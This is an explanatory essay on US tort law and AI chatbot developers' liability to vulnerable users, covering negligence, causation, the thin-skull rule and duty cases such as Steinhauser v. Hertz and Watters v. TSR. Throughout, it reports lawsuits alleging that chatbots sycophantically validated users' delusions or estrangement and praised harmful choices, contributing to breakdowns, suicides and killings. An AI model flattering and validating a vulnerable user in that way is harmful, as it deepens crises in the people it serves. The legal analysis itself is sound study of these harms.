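# User vulnerability and AI developers' liability in tort

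## What an injured user must prove, and where vulnerability enters

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. Since 2024, people in the United States have brought tort suits against the companies that make AI chatbots, programs that simulate conversation by generating replies to what a user types. Some plaintiffs (the people who sue) allege that a chatbot drew them into a mental-health crisis, and others are families who allege that one contributed to a suicide or a killing. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, lists nine suits brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in California's state courts between August and December 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October 2026.

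Developers often respond that the user was already ill or suicidal, or was using the product in a way its terms forbade. Does that reduce the damages the developer must pay?

A user's vulnerability can seem like a reason to limit the developer's liability. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot design for every hidden weakness among them, and when someone with a long psychiatric history breaks down while using an ordinary product, the harm may seem to come from his history rather than the product. But vulnerability can also seem like a reason to expect more care from the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes chatbots for emotional well-being and eldercare, growing use among teenagers, and the appeal of a companion that is always available, validates its user and does not judge him as a person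 might. A company that offers all this should expect some of its users to be vulnerable, and they are the ones who most need it to be careful.

Tort law does not fully adopt either view. Courts developed rules for vulnerable plaintiffs long before chatbots existed, and different rules apply to different parts of a claim.

### The elements of a claim

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, made largely by judges rather than legislatures, so the rules vary from state to state (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). A federal court can hear a tort case when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, according to U.S. Courts. But since the Supreme Court decided *Erie Railroad Company v. Tompkins* in 1938, federal courts have had to follow the common law of the state where they sit, according to the Federal Judicial Center.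 A federal judge in Florida who rules on a chatbot death is therefore usually applying Florida law, and a California judge may find the reasoning persuasive or ignore it. Federal law enters mainly as a defense, through the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of information provided by someone else.

This section uses one invented case to illustrate all the elements of negligence. A man who spent a month in hospital with mania some years ago begins to believe that radio broadcasts carry messages for him. He tells a chatbot, and for three weeks its replies endorse the belief and praise his insight. He stops sleeping, sets out one night to find the broadcasters, crashes his car and breaks his spine. He sues the developer for negligence and must prove a duty of care, breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

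A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a given kind of harm to a given kind of person. The judge decides whether one exists. In California, everyone has a general duty of care, and under the cases cited in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), one of the state's standard jury instructions, a court should make an exception only where public policy clearly supports it. The judge weighs, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct connects to it, and what burden a duty would put on the defendant. Nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger, and the developer might rely on that rule. But the rule does not protect a defendant who put the person in peril, so it matters a great deal whether the replies fed the delusion or merely failed to stop it. The kind of harm matters too. A physical injury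 like the man's broken spine poses no difficulty, but if he had suffered only three weeks of terror, he might have no negligence claim, because, as Ramakrishnan points out, the duty to avoid purely emotional injury exists only in narrow circumstances.

Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken, and a jury normally decides whether it occurred. The man might try to show that the developer knew its model was prone to sycophancy (agreeing with and validating the user, whether or not the user is right) and released it anyway. The company holds the evidence for that. Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff with a bad enough transcript will usually be able to obtain it, but that the expense may lower settlements or deter people from suing. He proposes that courts should send the question of breach to a jury on the basis of a plain malfunction alone, such as validating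 the delusions of a clearly psychotic user. Courts do not already follow this rule.

A factual cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. If the man's mania would have returned that month and put him on the same road on the same night whatever the chatbot produced, the developer's carelessness did not cause the harm. California jurors decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines as a more than remote or trivial factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. Even a very minor force counts if it did cause harm, but the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, so he loses if the probabilities are evenly balanced. Nobody can rerun the three weeks without the chatbot, and research doesn't yet help much because, as the Congressional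 Research Service notes, much of what is known about the effects of these products comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

Proximate cause is the legal limit on which consequences a wrongdoer must pay for. Courts need a limit because factual causes never run out; one California opinion observed that they stretch back "to the dawn of humanity". They usually draw it at what the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. A crash by a sleepless man in the grip of a delusion is arguably inside the line. If the tow truck that collected his car hit a cyclist an hour later, that would almost certainly be outside it. (Some courts use "proximate cause" as the name for both halves of causation, which makes their opinions confusing to read.)

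Damage, the last element, is here the broken spine and what follows from it.

The man can also sue in strict product liability, where he does not have to prove carelessness. He has to prove that a commercial seller sold him a defective product and that the defect was the factual and proximate cause of his injury. With a chatbot, he would nearly always allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. He would point to the way the developer trained the model to please users. Courts have more than one test for a design defect. Under the test in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the product must have performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would have expected "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way".

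It is uncertain whether an injured user can bring a strict product liability claim. Courts have often treated software as a service, and Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved whether it is a service or a product. On that reading, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The difference may matter less in practice, though, because a California appeal court held in 1998 that negligence and strict liability claims merge when liability depends on a design defect.

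### Six places to argue vulnerability

The developer in the invented case can bring up the man's history at six separate points.

1. It had no duty to protect someone so unusual. This is an argument about a class of people, so a judge can accept it before hearing any evidence, and the negligence claim then ends. Vulnerability can also work the other way here. California courts find a "special relationship", with a positive duty to protect, where the plaintiff is particularly vulnerable and dependent on a defendant who has some control over his welfare. The settled examples include people under arrest and students in class, which is some distance from a subscriber to an app. In a product claim the nearest equivalent is the yardstick itself, which is a hypothetical reasonable consumer. A man who trusted the replies because he was manic cannot make his own trust the standard.

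2. It took reasonable care, because nothing marked this man out. Now the argument is about the facts, and it depends on what the developer knew or should have found out. If he typed in the story of his hospital stay during the first week, his illness becomes a reason to expect more care from the developer. Courts already expect more care towards children, who are less able to recognise a risk.

3. The illness was the real cause. The law firm WSHB, writing about a suit over a killing in Connecticut, expected a central fight over whether the chatbot was a proximate cause or "a coincidental factor tied to the user's mental condition". In California the bare existence of another cause is no defence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor is responsible even if "some other person, condition, or event"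 was one as well, and the model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts is similar. The developer has to go further and argue that the same harm would have happened without it. Texas is harder on plaintiffs. The Texas Supreme Court requires that the negligence be a substantial factor on top of being a cause without which the injury would not have occurred, and it reads an "idea of responsibility" into that phrase. It was ruling on a crash that the law firm Gibson Dunn summarised in *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant's Negligence A Substantial Factor In Causing Injury*: a pickup driver lost control and crossed a 42-foot median into oncoming traffic, and the court held that this was the sole substantial factor, so the trainee driving the truck on the other side was not liable. One can imagine a developer casting a user's psychosis as the pickup.

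4. He chose to drive. If a court treats his decision as a superseding cause, a later act or event that ends the earlier wrongdoer's responsibility, the whole claim fails. Suicide is the standard example.

5. He was at fault himself. This defence, comparative fault, normally lowers the award without destroying the claim. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) the developer must prove that he was negligent and that his negligence was a substantial factor in his injury. Having had mania is not negligence; getting behind the wheel after days without sleep might be. If jurors put 30 percent of the responsibility on him and his losses come to $1 million, he collects $700,000. In a product claim misuse is a complete defence only when it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI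 No. 1207A. Strict Liability*.

6. The damages should be smaller, since a healthy user would have shrugged the replies off. This one mostly fails, because of the thin-skull rule, under which a wrongdoer pays for the full harm even if a hidden weakness made it worse than expected. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) applies it even where a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury. What the developer can avoid is paying for the illness he already had. Another California instruction, which Plaintiff Magazine's *The eggshell plaintiff* quotes, limits compensation for an existing physical or emotional condition to the effect of making it worse.

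Proof that a user was vulnerable can defeat a claim, reduce it, leave it unaffected or strengthen it, depending on which element is in dispute.

Foreseeability also means different things for different elements of the claim, and California's courts are unusually explicit about this. The judge decides duty, and considers only whether the general category of careless conduct is likely enough to produce this kind of harm. The jury decides breach and proximate cause, and looks at the particular defendant and the particular injury. A developer that argues it could not have foreseen harm to this particular user can therefore lose on duty before the judge and still win before the jury.

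For each side, one argument also weakens another. A developer that blames the crash entirely on a severe illness will struggle to persuade the same jurors that three weeks of conversation showed no sign of it. The more warning signs the plaintiff's lawyers find in the chat logs, the sicker he looks, and the easier it is to believe that he would have crashed anyway.

### The stages of a lawsuit

A case opens with a complaint setting out the plaintiff's allegations. The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts, asking the judge to end the case because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. In federal court, the judge must accept the alleged facts as true, but not the legal conclusions, and decide whether those facts add up to a plausible claim. That test comes from the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* decision,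 excerpted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*. No facts have been proved at this stage, even if the judge denies the motion. A judge who grants it may dismiss every claim or only some.

Courts can readily decide duty at this stage because it is a question of law. In 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Causation is harder to resolve this early. California judges ordinarily leave proximate cause to the jury, and decide it themselves only when the absence of causation is the only reasonable conclusion. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a Minnesota law journal's site, predicts that causation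 will decide the negligence claims and will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

If any claim survives, the two sides exchange evidence in discovery, when a plaintiff can demand internal documents. Either side may then move for summary judgment. The judge can decide the case then if the important facts are not in dispute, but may not choose between conflicting accounts of them. A ruling that sends the case to trial means only that a jury has something to decide.

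At trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that his version is more likely than not to be true. The verdict settles what happened between these parties and does not bind the next jury. According to U.S. Courts, the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or a settlement. A settlement decides no point of law, and its terms are often private. Cases that reached a federal trial did so a median of 27 months after filing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2020).

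The loser can appeal. Federal appeal judges accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and focus on whether that court applied the law correctly. Their published decisions bind the trial courts below them, but a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind those courts, even if other judges and lawyers quote it widely.

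## Steinhauser v. Hertz: the thin-skull rule and its limits

Since the nineteenth century, American courts have rejected the argument that a healthier person would have suffered less harm. The older case closest to a chatbot user's breakdown is *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corporation* (1970), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied New York law to a mental illness that followed a minor car crash.

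On September 4, 1964, 14-year-old Cynthia Steinhauser was travelling through New York State with her parents when a Hertz car crossed a double yellow line and hit the side of theirs. Nobody in the family was physically injured. Within minutes, according to her parents, she was glassy-eyed and agitated, and her father had to restrain her when the other driver walked over. In the days that followed she came to believe that knives and bullets were coming through the windows. She assaulted her parents and attempted suicide. Three hospitals treated her that autumn, and the final diagnosis was an acute schizophrenic reaction. She later spent more than a year in hospital for long-term therapy, and the evidence at trial was that she would probably have to go back.

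Nobody contradicted the testimony that Cynthia had never had such symptoms before the crash. But two years earlier she had fallen from a horse, suffered a minor concussion and missed a month of school, and the first hospital's notes described low moods and overeating after someone else bought a horse she loved. Her psychiatrist testified that a person can be predisposed to schizophrenia but need a "precipitating factor" to develop it. He thought Cynthia already had a "prepsychotic" personality but might have led a normal life had the crash not happened. A second psychiatrist who treated her called the crash the last straw. The defence expert agreed that emotional strain can bring on schizophrenia in "fertile soil", but thought she already had the illness before the crash.

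### The instruction that went wrong

The trial judge would not put the psychiatrists' account to the jury. He made Cynthia's lawyer argue either that she had been perfectly normal and the crash gave her schizophrenia, or that she already had the disease and the crash made it worse. "There is no inbetween position," he said. The lawyer protested that there were "a host of other positions", but when the judge asked for authority, the lawyer cited *Palsgraf*, which did not support his argument.

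The jurors heard that the defendants were liable if the crash caused the schizophrenia, and not liable if Cynthia "already had the disease". After several hours, they asked whether they had to find for her if the crash was "the precipitating factor, but not the cause of the illness". The judge reread his instructions on proximate cause, and ten minutes later the jurors found for the defendants.

The appeal court reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that the jurors' question "showed how well they had perceived the true issue". There was medical evidence that Cynthia had some degree of pathology, which might never have developed into schizophrenia without the shock of the crash. If jurors believed that, she could recover for the schizophrenia. Friendly relied on *McCahill v. New York Transportation Company* (1911), in which a taxi broke a man's thigh and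 he died two days later of delirium tremens, a dangerous reaction to alcohol withdrawal. A doctor testified that the injury had "precipitated" the attack, meaning it "hurried up" the attack, and New York's highest court allowed recovery for the death.

The ruling did not settle whether the crash had in fact made Cynthia ill. A new jury would have to decide that, and Friendly added a warning about what she might collect if she won. The evidence suggested that she was "a good prospect" for schizophrenia, and the defendants could try to show that she would have developed it in any event, which would lower the damages. Exact prediction might be impossible even for psychiatrists, but he thought a jury "ideally suited" to the problem. (He did not explain why jurors should do better at it than psychiatrists.)

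New York's Appellate Division, a state court, followed *Steinhauser* in *Bartolone v. Jeckovich* (1984). Angelo Bartolone was a 48-year-old carpenter who lived alone and spent about four hours a day bodybuilding. His mother and sister had died of cancer, and his doctors thought he trained to ward off illness and avoid physicians. In 1976 a four-car collision left him with whiplash and a strained back, for which he was not hospitalized. But he became convinced that his body was failing, and because he had relied on training to cope, he had a mental breakdown. By the time of trial he was hearing voices and refusing to wash.

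The jury awarded $500,000. The trial judge could not believe that such a small accident had done so much harm, and offered Bartolone a choice between $30,000 and a new trial. He refused and appealed, and the appeal judges unanimously restored the full sum. His experts said that he had been schizophrenic before the accident, whereas Cynthia's said that she had not, but the court applied the same rule. It also rejected the argument that he should get nothing because the illness might have come anyway. The defence expert, who had never seen Bartolone, had testified that the accident made no difference and that Bartolone was after money. The opinion does not discuss a partial reduction for the chance of a later breakdown. A defendant who argues only that the accident had no effect can have no evidence to support such a reduction.

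### Where the rule comes from

Law students often learn the thin-skull rule from *Vosburg v. Putney*, an 1891 Wisconsin case. Bentley (2017) retells it for other plaintiffs' lawyers in *Presenting the "unusually susceptible" plaintiff to a jury*. A twelve-year-old kicked a fourteen-year-old in the shin in a classroom, unaware that the older boy had injured his leg sledding the month before. The kick left the older boy permanently incapacitated. The court held the kicker liable for all the direct results, "whether they could or could not have been foreseen by him".

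The image of the thin skull comes from the 1901 English case *Dulieu v. White*. A carriage crashed into a pub, and a pregnant woman working behind the bar went into shock and gave birth prematurely. The court said that a defendant could not answer an injured person's claim by pointing to "an unusually thin skull or an unusually weak heart". *The Thin Skull Plaintiff Concept* (Bahr and Graham, 1982) found that American judges had already been applying the same principle for decades before *Dulieu*, mostly without citing any precedent. In 1875 the Iowa Supreme Court wrote that if any court had ever recognised the opposite doctrine, under which a victim's frailty would defeat the claim, "the sooner, in the interest of humanity, it is abandoned the better". A Minnesota court reasoned in 1892 that, under that doctrine, if a railway's negligence set a carriage on fire and everyone escaped except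 one passenger who was too sick or lame to move, that passenger could recover nothing.

Early writers also tried to justify the rule. A 1903 treatise, which Bahr and Graham discuss, argued that without it susceptible people would go about their business with more apprehension and less protection than their neighbours, and that defences based on predisposition would lead to endless expert speculation. Friendly's remark about damages again allowed some of that speculation.

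After a 1961 ruling known as *The Wagon Mound* limited liability in negligence to foreseeable kinds of damage, English courts had to test the thin-skull rule again. In *Smith v. Leech Brain* (1962), a worker burned his lip on molten metal through his employer's negligence. The burn triggered pre-cancerous cells in the lip, and he died three years later. According to E-lawresources' *Smith v Leech Brain*, the employer was liable because the burn was foreseeable, and the worker's widow did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the cancer.

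The current American statement of the thin-skull rule is section 31 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow although it does not bind them. The section covers a plaintiff's mental as well as physical condition. The drafters looked for an American case that disavowed the rule and found none. "Every United States jurisdiction adheres to the thin-skull rule," they wrote, in a note that Bentley quotes.

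### What the rule does

Harvard's casebook chapter *Proximate Cause* reprints *Benn v. Thomas* (1994), in which the Iowa Supreme Court explained the thin-skull rule with unusual precision. Loras Benn had heart disease and diabetes. A driver rear-ended the van he was riding in, bruising his chest and breaking his ankle. Six days later he died of a heart attack. The trial judge gave the jury only a general instruction on proximate cause, and the jurors awarded $17,000 for the injuries and nothing for the death. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the judge should also have instructed the jury on the thin-skull rule.

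Proximate cause ordinarily limits liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen. Under *Benn*, however, once a plaintiff proves that the defendant caused some injury, the defendant is liable for its full extent, foreseeable or not. The driver could therefore be liable for a heart attack he had no reason to foresee, as long as he could have foreseen that hitting a van might hurt someone inside.

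The thin-skull rule does not create a duty of care or help prove that a defendant was careless. If the Hertz driver had stayed on his own side of the road and Cynthia had broken down at the sight of his headlights, she would have had no claim, even if her illness was real.

The thin-skull rule does not prove factual cause, although Bahr and Graham complain that lawyers and judges keep confusing the two issues. A defendant who says that a driver's backache is an old posture problem, or that a plaintiff's insanity came from syphilis and would have appeared without the crash, is denying that the accident did any harm. The plaintiff has to prove that it did before the rule can help. In *Stoleson v. United States* (1983), a munitions worker who had inhaled too much nitroglycerine became convinced that her heart was permanently damaged. Judge Richard Posner accepted that the thin-skull rule covered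 mental harm, but she still lost. McQuade (2001) explains in *The Eggshell Skull Rule and Related Problems in Recovery for Mental Harm* that she had not shown that she would have escaped hypochondria without the exposure.

Some courts also require that some injury be foreseeable before they apply the thin-skull rule. Under the UNC School of Government's *Proximate Cause—Peculiar Susceptibility* (2024), a North Carolina jury instruction for motor accidents, jurors decide whether a reasonable person would have expected the conduct to injure someone of ordinary physical or mental condition. If so, the defendant is liable for all the harm, however unusual. If not, the plaintiff can recover only if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, of the weakness.

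### Harm that would have come anyway

Friendly's warning about damages has a Canadian counterpart in the crumbling skull rule, under which a defendant does not pay for deterioration that was already under way. In *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), a man with a history of back trouble was in two car crashes and later herniated a disc while exercising. The defendants argued that he had been predisposed to it. Justice Major of the Supreme Court of Canada, in a passage quoted in Alexi's *The crumbling skull and the thinning skull*, explained that a pre-existing condition is part of the plaintiff's "original position", and that a defendant has to return the plaintiff to that position but not to a better one. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Thin skull & crumbling skull* distinguishes a thin skull, which is weak but stable, from a crumbling skull, which was already getting worse.

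Athey recovered in full. The trial judge had estimated that the crashes contributed 25 percent to the injury and reduced the award to that share. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because there was no finding of a measurable risk that the disc would have herniated without the crashes. The size of a discount depends on what would have happened without the defendant's negligence, not on how much of the injury a judge attributes to the plaintiff's existing back condition.

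Suppose that a crash precipitates a mental illness that costs the plaintiff $100,000 a year for 20 years, or $2 million (ignoring interest and inflation). The jury finds a 30 percent chance that her existing condition would have caused the same loss soon afterwards. She recovers the loss multiplied by the chance that she would have escaped it:

$2,000,000 × (1 − 0.30) = $1,400,000

Damages also depend on when she would have become ill without the crash. If the illness would have begun only after ten years, the crash caused her whole loss for the first ten, and the discount applies only to the second ten. She then gets $1,000,000 plus 70 percent of $1,000,000, or $1.7 million. A defendant who wants a large reduction therefore needs evidence of when she would have become ill, as well as whether she would have.

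The 30 percent risk can reduce damages even though it falls short of more likely than not. A British Columbia decision that Alexi excerpts treats such risks like any other hypothetical event, which a defendant need not prove on the balance of probabilities. Another, *Perry v. Vargas* (2012), in Alexi's *Can a finding of a crumbling skull affect damages?*, confirms that the reduction does not affect causation. So a 60 percent chance of later illness would reduce the $2 million to $800,000, not to zero. The New York judges in *McCahill* took a similar view: the likelihood of a later death from existing causes was "an important element in fixing damages, but it is not a defense". It becomes a defence only if the same breakdown would probably have happened at the same time without the crash, because then the crash was not a factual cause.

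*Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a 1932 New Hampshire case, takes the discount about as far as it can go. A boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an exposed wire that the utility should have protected, and died of the shock. The court held that the damages should be drastically lower if the fall would have killed him anyway. The discount is separate from comparative fault, which depends on the plaintiff's own carelessness.

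The Judicial Council of California has one jury instruction for unusually susceptible plaintiffs (No. 3928) and another for existing conditions made worse (No. 3927). Neither mentions a plaintiff like Cynthia, who did not yet have the illness but might have developed it later. Lawyers presumably have to raise that possibility through expert evidence and argument.

When an earlier condition is hard to separate from the new harm, much depends on who has the burden of proof. The New Jersey Courts' model charge rules out damages that are due solely to an earlier condition, but a footnote cites a decision that shifts the burden to defendants who have "vastly greater access than plaintiff to crucial proofs". A chatbot user's lawyers could cite that decision when the evidence is in the developer's internal records. It would help them less when the evidence is in the user's medical history, which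 the user knows better than the developer does.

Chamallas (2024) argues that awards to children from impoverished neighbourhoods should reflect the "intensified injuries" they suffer because of earlier trauma. The thin-skull rule supports this. But a history of trauma is also good evidence that a child would have become ill anyway, so the discount is uncomfortably easy to apply to the people who most need the rule.

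### Purely emotional harm

Cynthia had no physical injury, which would have been a serious obstacle in some states. New York had already stopped requiring a physical impact, and allowed recovery for mental injury with definite physical symptoms that doctors could clearly prove. California does not require a physical injury either, according to a decision in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1623*, but the distress must be serious. The state's instruction No. 1620, which Shouse Law Group quotes, defines serious distress by whether "an ordinary, reasonable person" could cope with it, rather than whether the plaintiff could.

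At this point, a claim for emotional harm fails if an ordinary person could have coped, however badly the plaintiff was affected. Even among the states that treat mental harm like physical harm (about a dozen in 2001, by the count McQuade cites), not all apply the thin-skull rule to it, and some limit recovery to what an ordinary person would have suffered. The usual exception is for a defendant who knew the plaintiff was susceptible and went ahead anyway.

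McQuade thinks the ordinary-person test rests on bad psychology, because fright seldom if ever causes serious, lasting mental illness in someone with no predisposition. If that is right, the test bars claims by most people with serious injuries and allows claims by people who will soon recover. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it would need better evidence than he gives. But it fits both Cynthia and Bartolone, whose own doctors described a weakness that predated the crash.

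When an ordinary person would have been badly distressed but the plaintiff was affected far worse, it is unsettled whether she recovers for all of her harm or only for what an ordinary person would have suffered. Harvard's casebook presents this to students as an open question, and McQuade calls the rule's status for mental harm "far from clear". Full recovery seems the better answer because it matches *Benn*, where proof of some injury allowed recovery for the rest, and because No. 3928 contains no exception for emotional harm.

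### A chatbot user with earlier depression

In a hypothetical case, a woman who had two episodes of severe depression in her twenties has been well for four years. After a quarrel with her sister, she starts talking to a chatbot every night. For two months it agrees that her family despises her, and it praises her for cutting them off. She relapses, spends six weeks in hospital and cannot work for a year. We assume that she has proved a duty and a breach.

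The developer's argument that the user was already prone to depression is no defence to liability under *Steinhauser*. The jurors have to decide only whether these conversations precipitated this relapse, not whether a chatbot could make a healthy woman depressed.

eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* relays an account of a March 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which found that chatbots may amplify delusional beliefs, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Researchers had not established that chatbots cause new psychosis in people with no earlier vulnerability. The review concerned psychosis, and no general finding can show what happened to one user. But a developer that treats the missing evidence about users with no earlier vulnerability as a complete answer to a claim repeats the trial judge's mistake in *Steinhauser*, because it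 ignores the person who was vulnerable but might have stayed well without the chatbot.

The developer could argue more persuasively that the relapse came first, and that she was up all night with a chatbot because she was already depressed. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, expect this to be the companies' first defence, and Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, compares it to the long dispute over cannabis and psychosis. OpenAI may be making a similar argument in the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. According to the think tank AEI, the company's answer disputes the cause and cites his earlier problems. If the jurors accept that the illness came first and would have run the same course without the chatbot, the claim fails even under the thin-skull rule. Dated chat logs, compared with what her family and doctors noticed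 and when, would probably be the best evidence for either side.

If she wins on causation, the jury can still reduce her damages, because her two earlier episodes are evidence that she would have had a third anyway. If she was already mildly depressed when the conversations began, No. 3927 limits her to damages for the worsening.

The greater danger to her claim is that a court may classify the relapse as purely emotional harm. A California court would then ask whether an ordinary, reasonable person could have coped with two months of those replies, and plenty of people would have closed the app. Her depression could not defeat the claim under the thin-skull rule, but it might under this test. Her best response would be that the developer knew her history because she had typed it into the chat. The court in Steinhauser did not have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its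 software has processed.

A developer could also object that judges made this rule for kicks, burns and collisions, which injure people regardless of what they believe. Words affect readers through their beliefs, and adults can reject what they read. History gives this objection some support, since American courts at first refused all claims for negligently caused mental harm, and the 1965 Restatement's version of the rule mentioned only "a physical condition".

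But the cases do not divide along that line. In *Dulieu*, as Bahr and Graham point out, the carriage never touched the woman behind the bar; fright caused her harm. The passenger in the Minnesota case of 1892 went into convulsions after two streetcars nearly collided. Both were in physical danger, which a chatbot user usually isn't, but courts have also awarded damages for harm caused by words alone. McQuade describes cases in which people recovered damages for mental suffering after receiving telegrams about a death that were meant for another family. Harvard's casebook cites *Stafford v. Neurological Medicine* (1987), in which a defendant was liable for a patient's suicide after carelessly letting her receive mail that wrongly indicated a brain tumour.

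The objection is stronger against breach. Crossing a double yellow line is careless whoever is in the oncoming car, so Cynthia's lawyers never had to argue that the driver owed special care to a fragile girl. Praising a user for trusting her instincts, by contrast, is harmless to most users and may be careless only because this user is vulnerable. The thin-skull rule cannot make the praise careless, since the rule applies only after the plaintiff has shown that the developer wronged her.

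## Watters v. TSR: is there a duty to unusually susceptible users?

If a chatbot's praise is harmless to most users, a vulnerable user can win a negligence claim only if the developer owed a duty to people like him. The strongest older authority against such a duty is *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990). A mother blamed her son's suicide on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case under Kentucky law.

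### A game with a million buyers

Johnny Burnett and his friends played Dungeons & Dragons after school and at weekends for several years. He died by suicide in September 1987. His mother, Sheila Watters, sued the game's publisher, TSR, alleging that the game had absorbed him until he lost touch with reality and "lost control of his own independent will". Players sit at a table and play characters in an imaginary ancient world while one of them narrates and dice rolls determine what happens. TSR had sold more than a million copies, and many schools and libraries used the game.

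Watters claimed that TSR had been careless in distributing the game to "mentally fragile persons" and that it should have warned that players might lose control of their minds. The trial judge granted TSR summary judgment under the First Amendment. On appeal, Judge David Nelson thought ordinary tort law was enough to resolve the case, although no Kentucky court had decided a similar one. He wrote that letting a jury consider either claim would stretch foreseeability and ordinary care until they lost "all normal meaning".

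He answered the first claim on practical grounds. TSR could not examine the mental condition of every prospective player, so it could keep the game from all the fragile ones only if it stopped selling it. He was confident that no Kentucky court would let a jury find the mere sale of a parlor game negligent.

Nelson had more trouble with the claim about warnings. Kentucky law requires manufacturers to warn of dangers that they know about and their expected users do not. Johnny was an expected user, and nobody suggested that he or his mother knew of any danger, so the claim depended on what TSR knew. Nelson reasoned that if Johnny's own mother could not foresee the suicide, there was no reason to think that TSR could. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company with a million customers may notice a pattern that no single parent could see. But Watters did not show such a pattern.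 She needed evidence at summary judgment, and her affidavit offered one sentence about having read of the game's "dangerous propensities" in the Paducah Sun and other publications. Nelson found two criminal cases in which a defendant had tried to connect a violent crime with the game. One defendant had no evidence of a connection, and the other had given the police several conflicting stories.

The two parts of the ruling therefore differ in reach. Under the first, selling an ordinary game is not careless merely because some buyers are fragile, and better evidence about Johnny would not have changed that. The claim about warnings failed for want of proof, and a plaintiff who could show a known danger might do better. (Nelson also held that the suicide broke the chain of causation, which would have defeated both claims even if TSR had owed a duty.)

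### Why the thin-skull rule cannot fill the gap

Suppose a publisher sells a board game in a tin with a jagged edge. The edge could cut anyone, so the publisher has a duty to every player to make it smoother. If the edge cuts a boy with haemophilia and he bleeds for days, the publisher is liable for the full extent of his injury under the thin-skull rule.

Now suppose the tin is smooth, but a dye in the ink makes one player in a million collapse. That player may be hurt just as badly, but the publisher has not been careless towards players in general, so there is no wrong for which the thin-skull rule could extend liability. The player can recover only if the publisher had a duty to protect people sensitive to the dye. Sheila Watters was in the same position, because she alleged a danger to fragile children, not to children generally.

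Some chatbot plaintiffs can avoid this difficulty. If a model urged a user to hurt himself, his lawyers can argue that the reply was careless no matter who received it. On that argument, his depression affects only how much harm followed.

### Songs, films and games

Two years before *Watters*, a California appeal court rejected a similar claim about music. John McCollum, a 19-year-old who abused alcohol and had serious emotional problems, died by suicide in October 1984 while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Earlier that evening he had played the song "Suicide Solution". His family sued Osbourne and CBS, alleging that they had courted troubled adolescents with lyrics that addressed the listener as "you", knowing that many were struggling with alienation or drugs. Although these allegations were strong, the case ended on a demurrer.

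In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988), Justice Croskey held that the First Amendment barred the suit and that the defendants owed no duty in any event. He required "a very high degree of foreseeability" because preventing this kind of harm would mean restraining art. He would not make performers limit their work to avoid ideas that "may adversely affect emotionally troubled individuals". Neither knowing that the audience included such people nor seeking them out was enough to create a duty.

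The family relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station was held liable for a motorist's death. The station had announced live where a traveling disc jockey would stop next and offered a prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers chasing him forced the motorist into the center divider. In 1988, Croskey distinguished *Weirum* because the station had urged its listeners on in real time, whereas Osbourne had made his recordings years earlier, with "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". Lawyers on both sides of a chatbot case have reason to study that wording.

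Other plaintiffs also lost. In 1979 a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that three television networks had "intoxicated" a boy with violence until he shot an elderly neighbour. Parents in Rhode Island lost a suit over a 13-year-old who died after watching a stunt on a talk show. The Los Angeles Times' *Pop/Rock* (1992) reported that the US Supreme Court had let stand rulings against the plaintiffs in two more suits against Osbourne, both from Georgia. *James v. Meow Media, Inc* (2002) arose from a school shooting by a 14-year-old in Kentucky. *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002) reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims against makers of violent games, films and websites, partly on First Amendment grounds.

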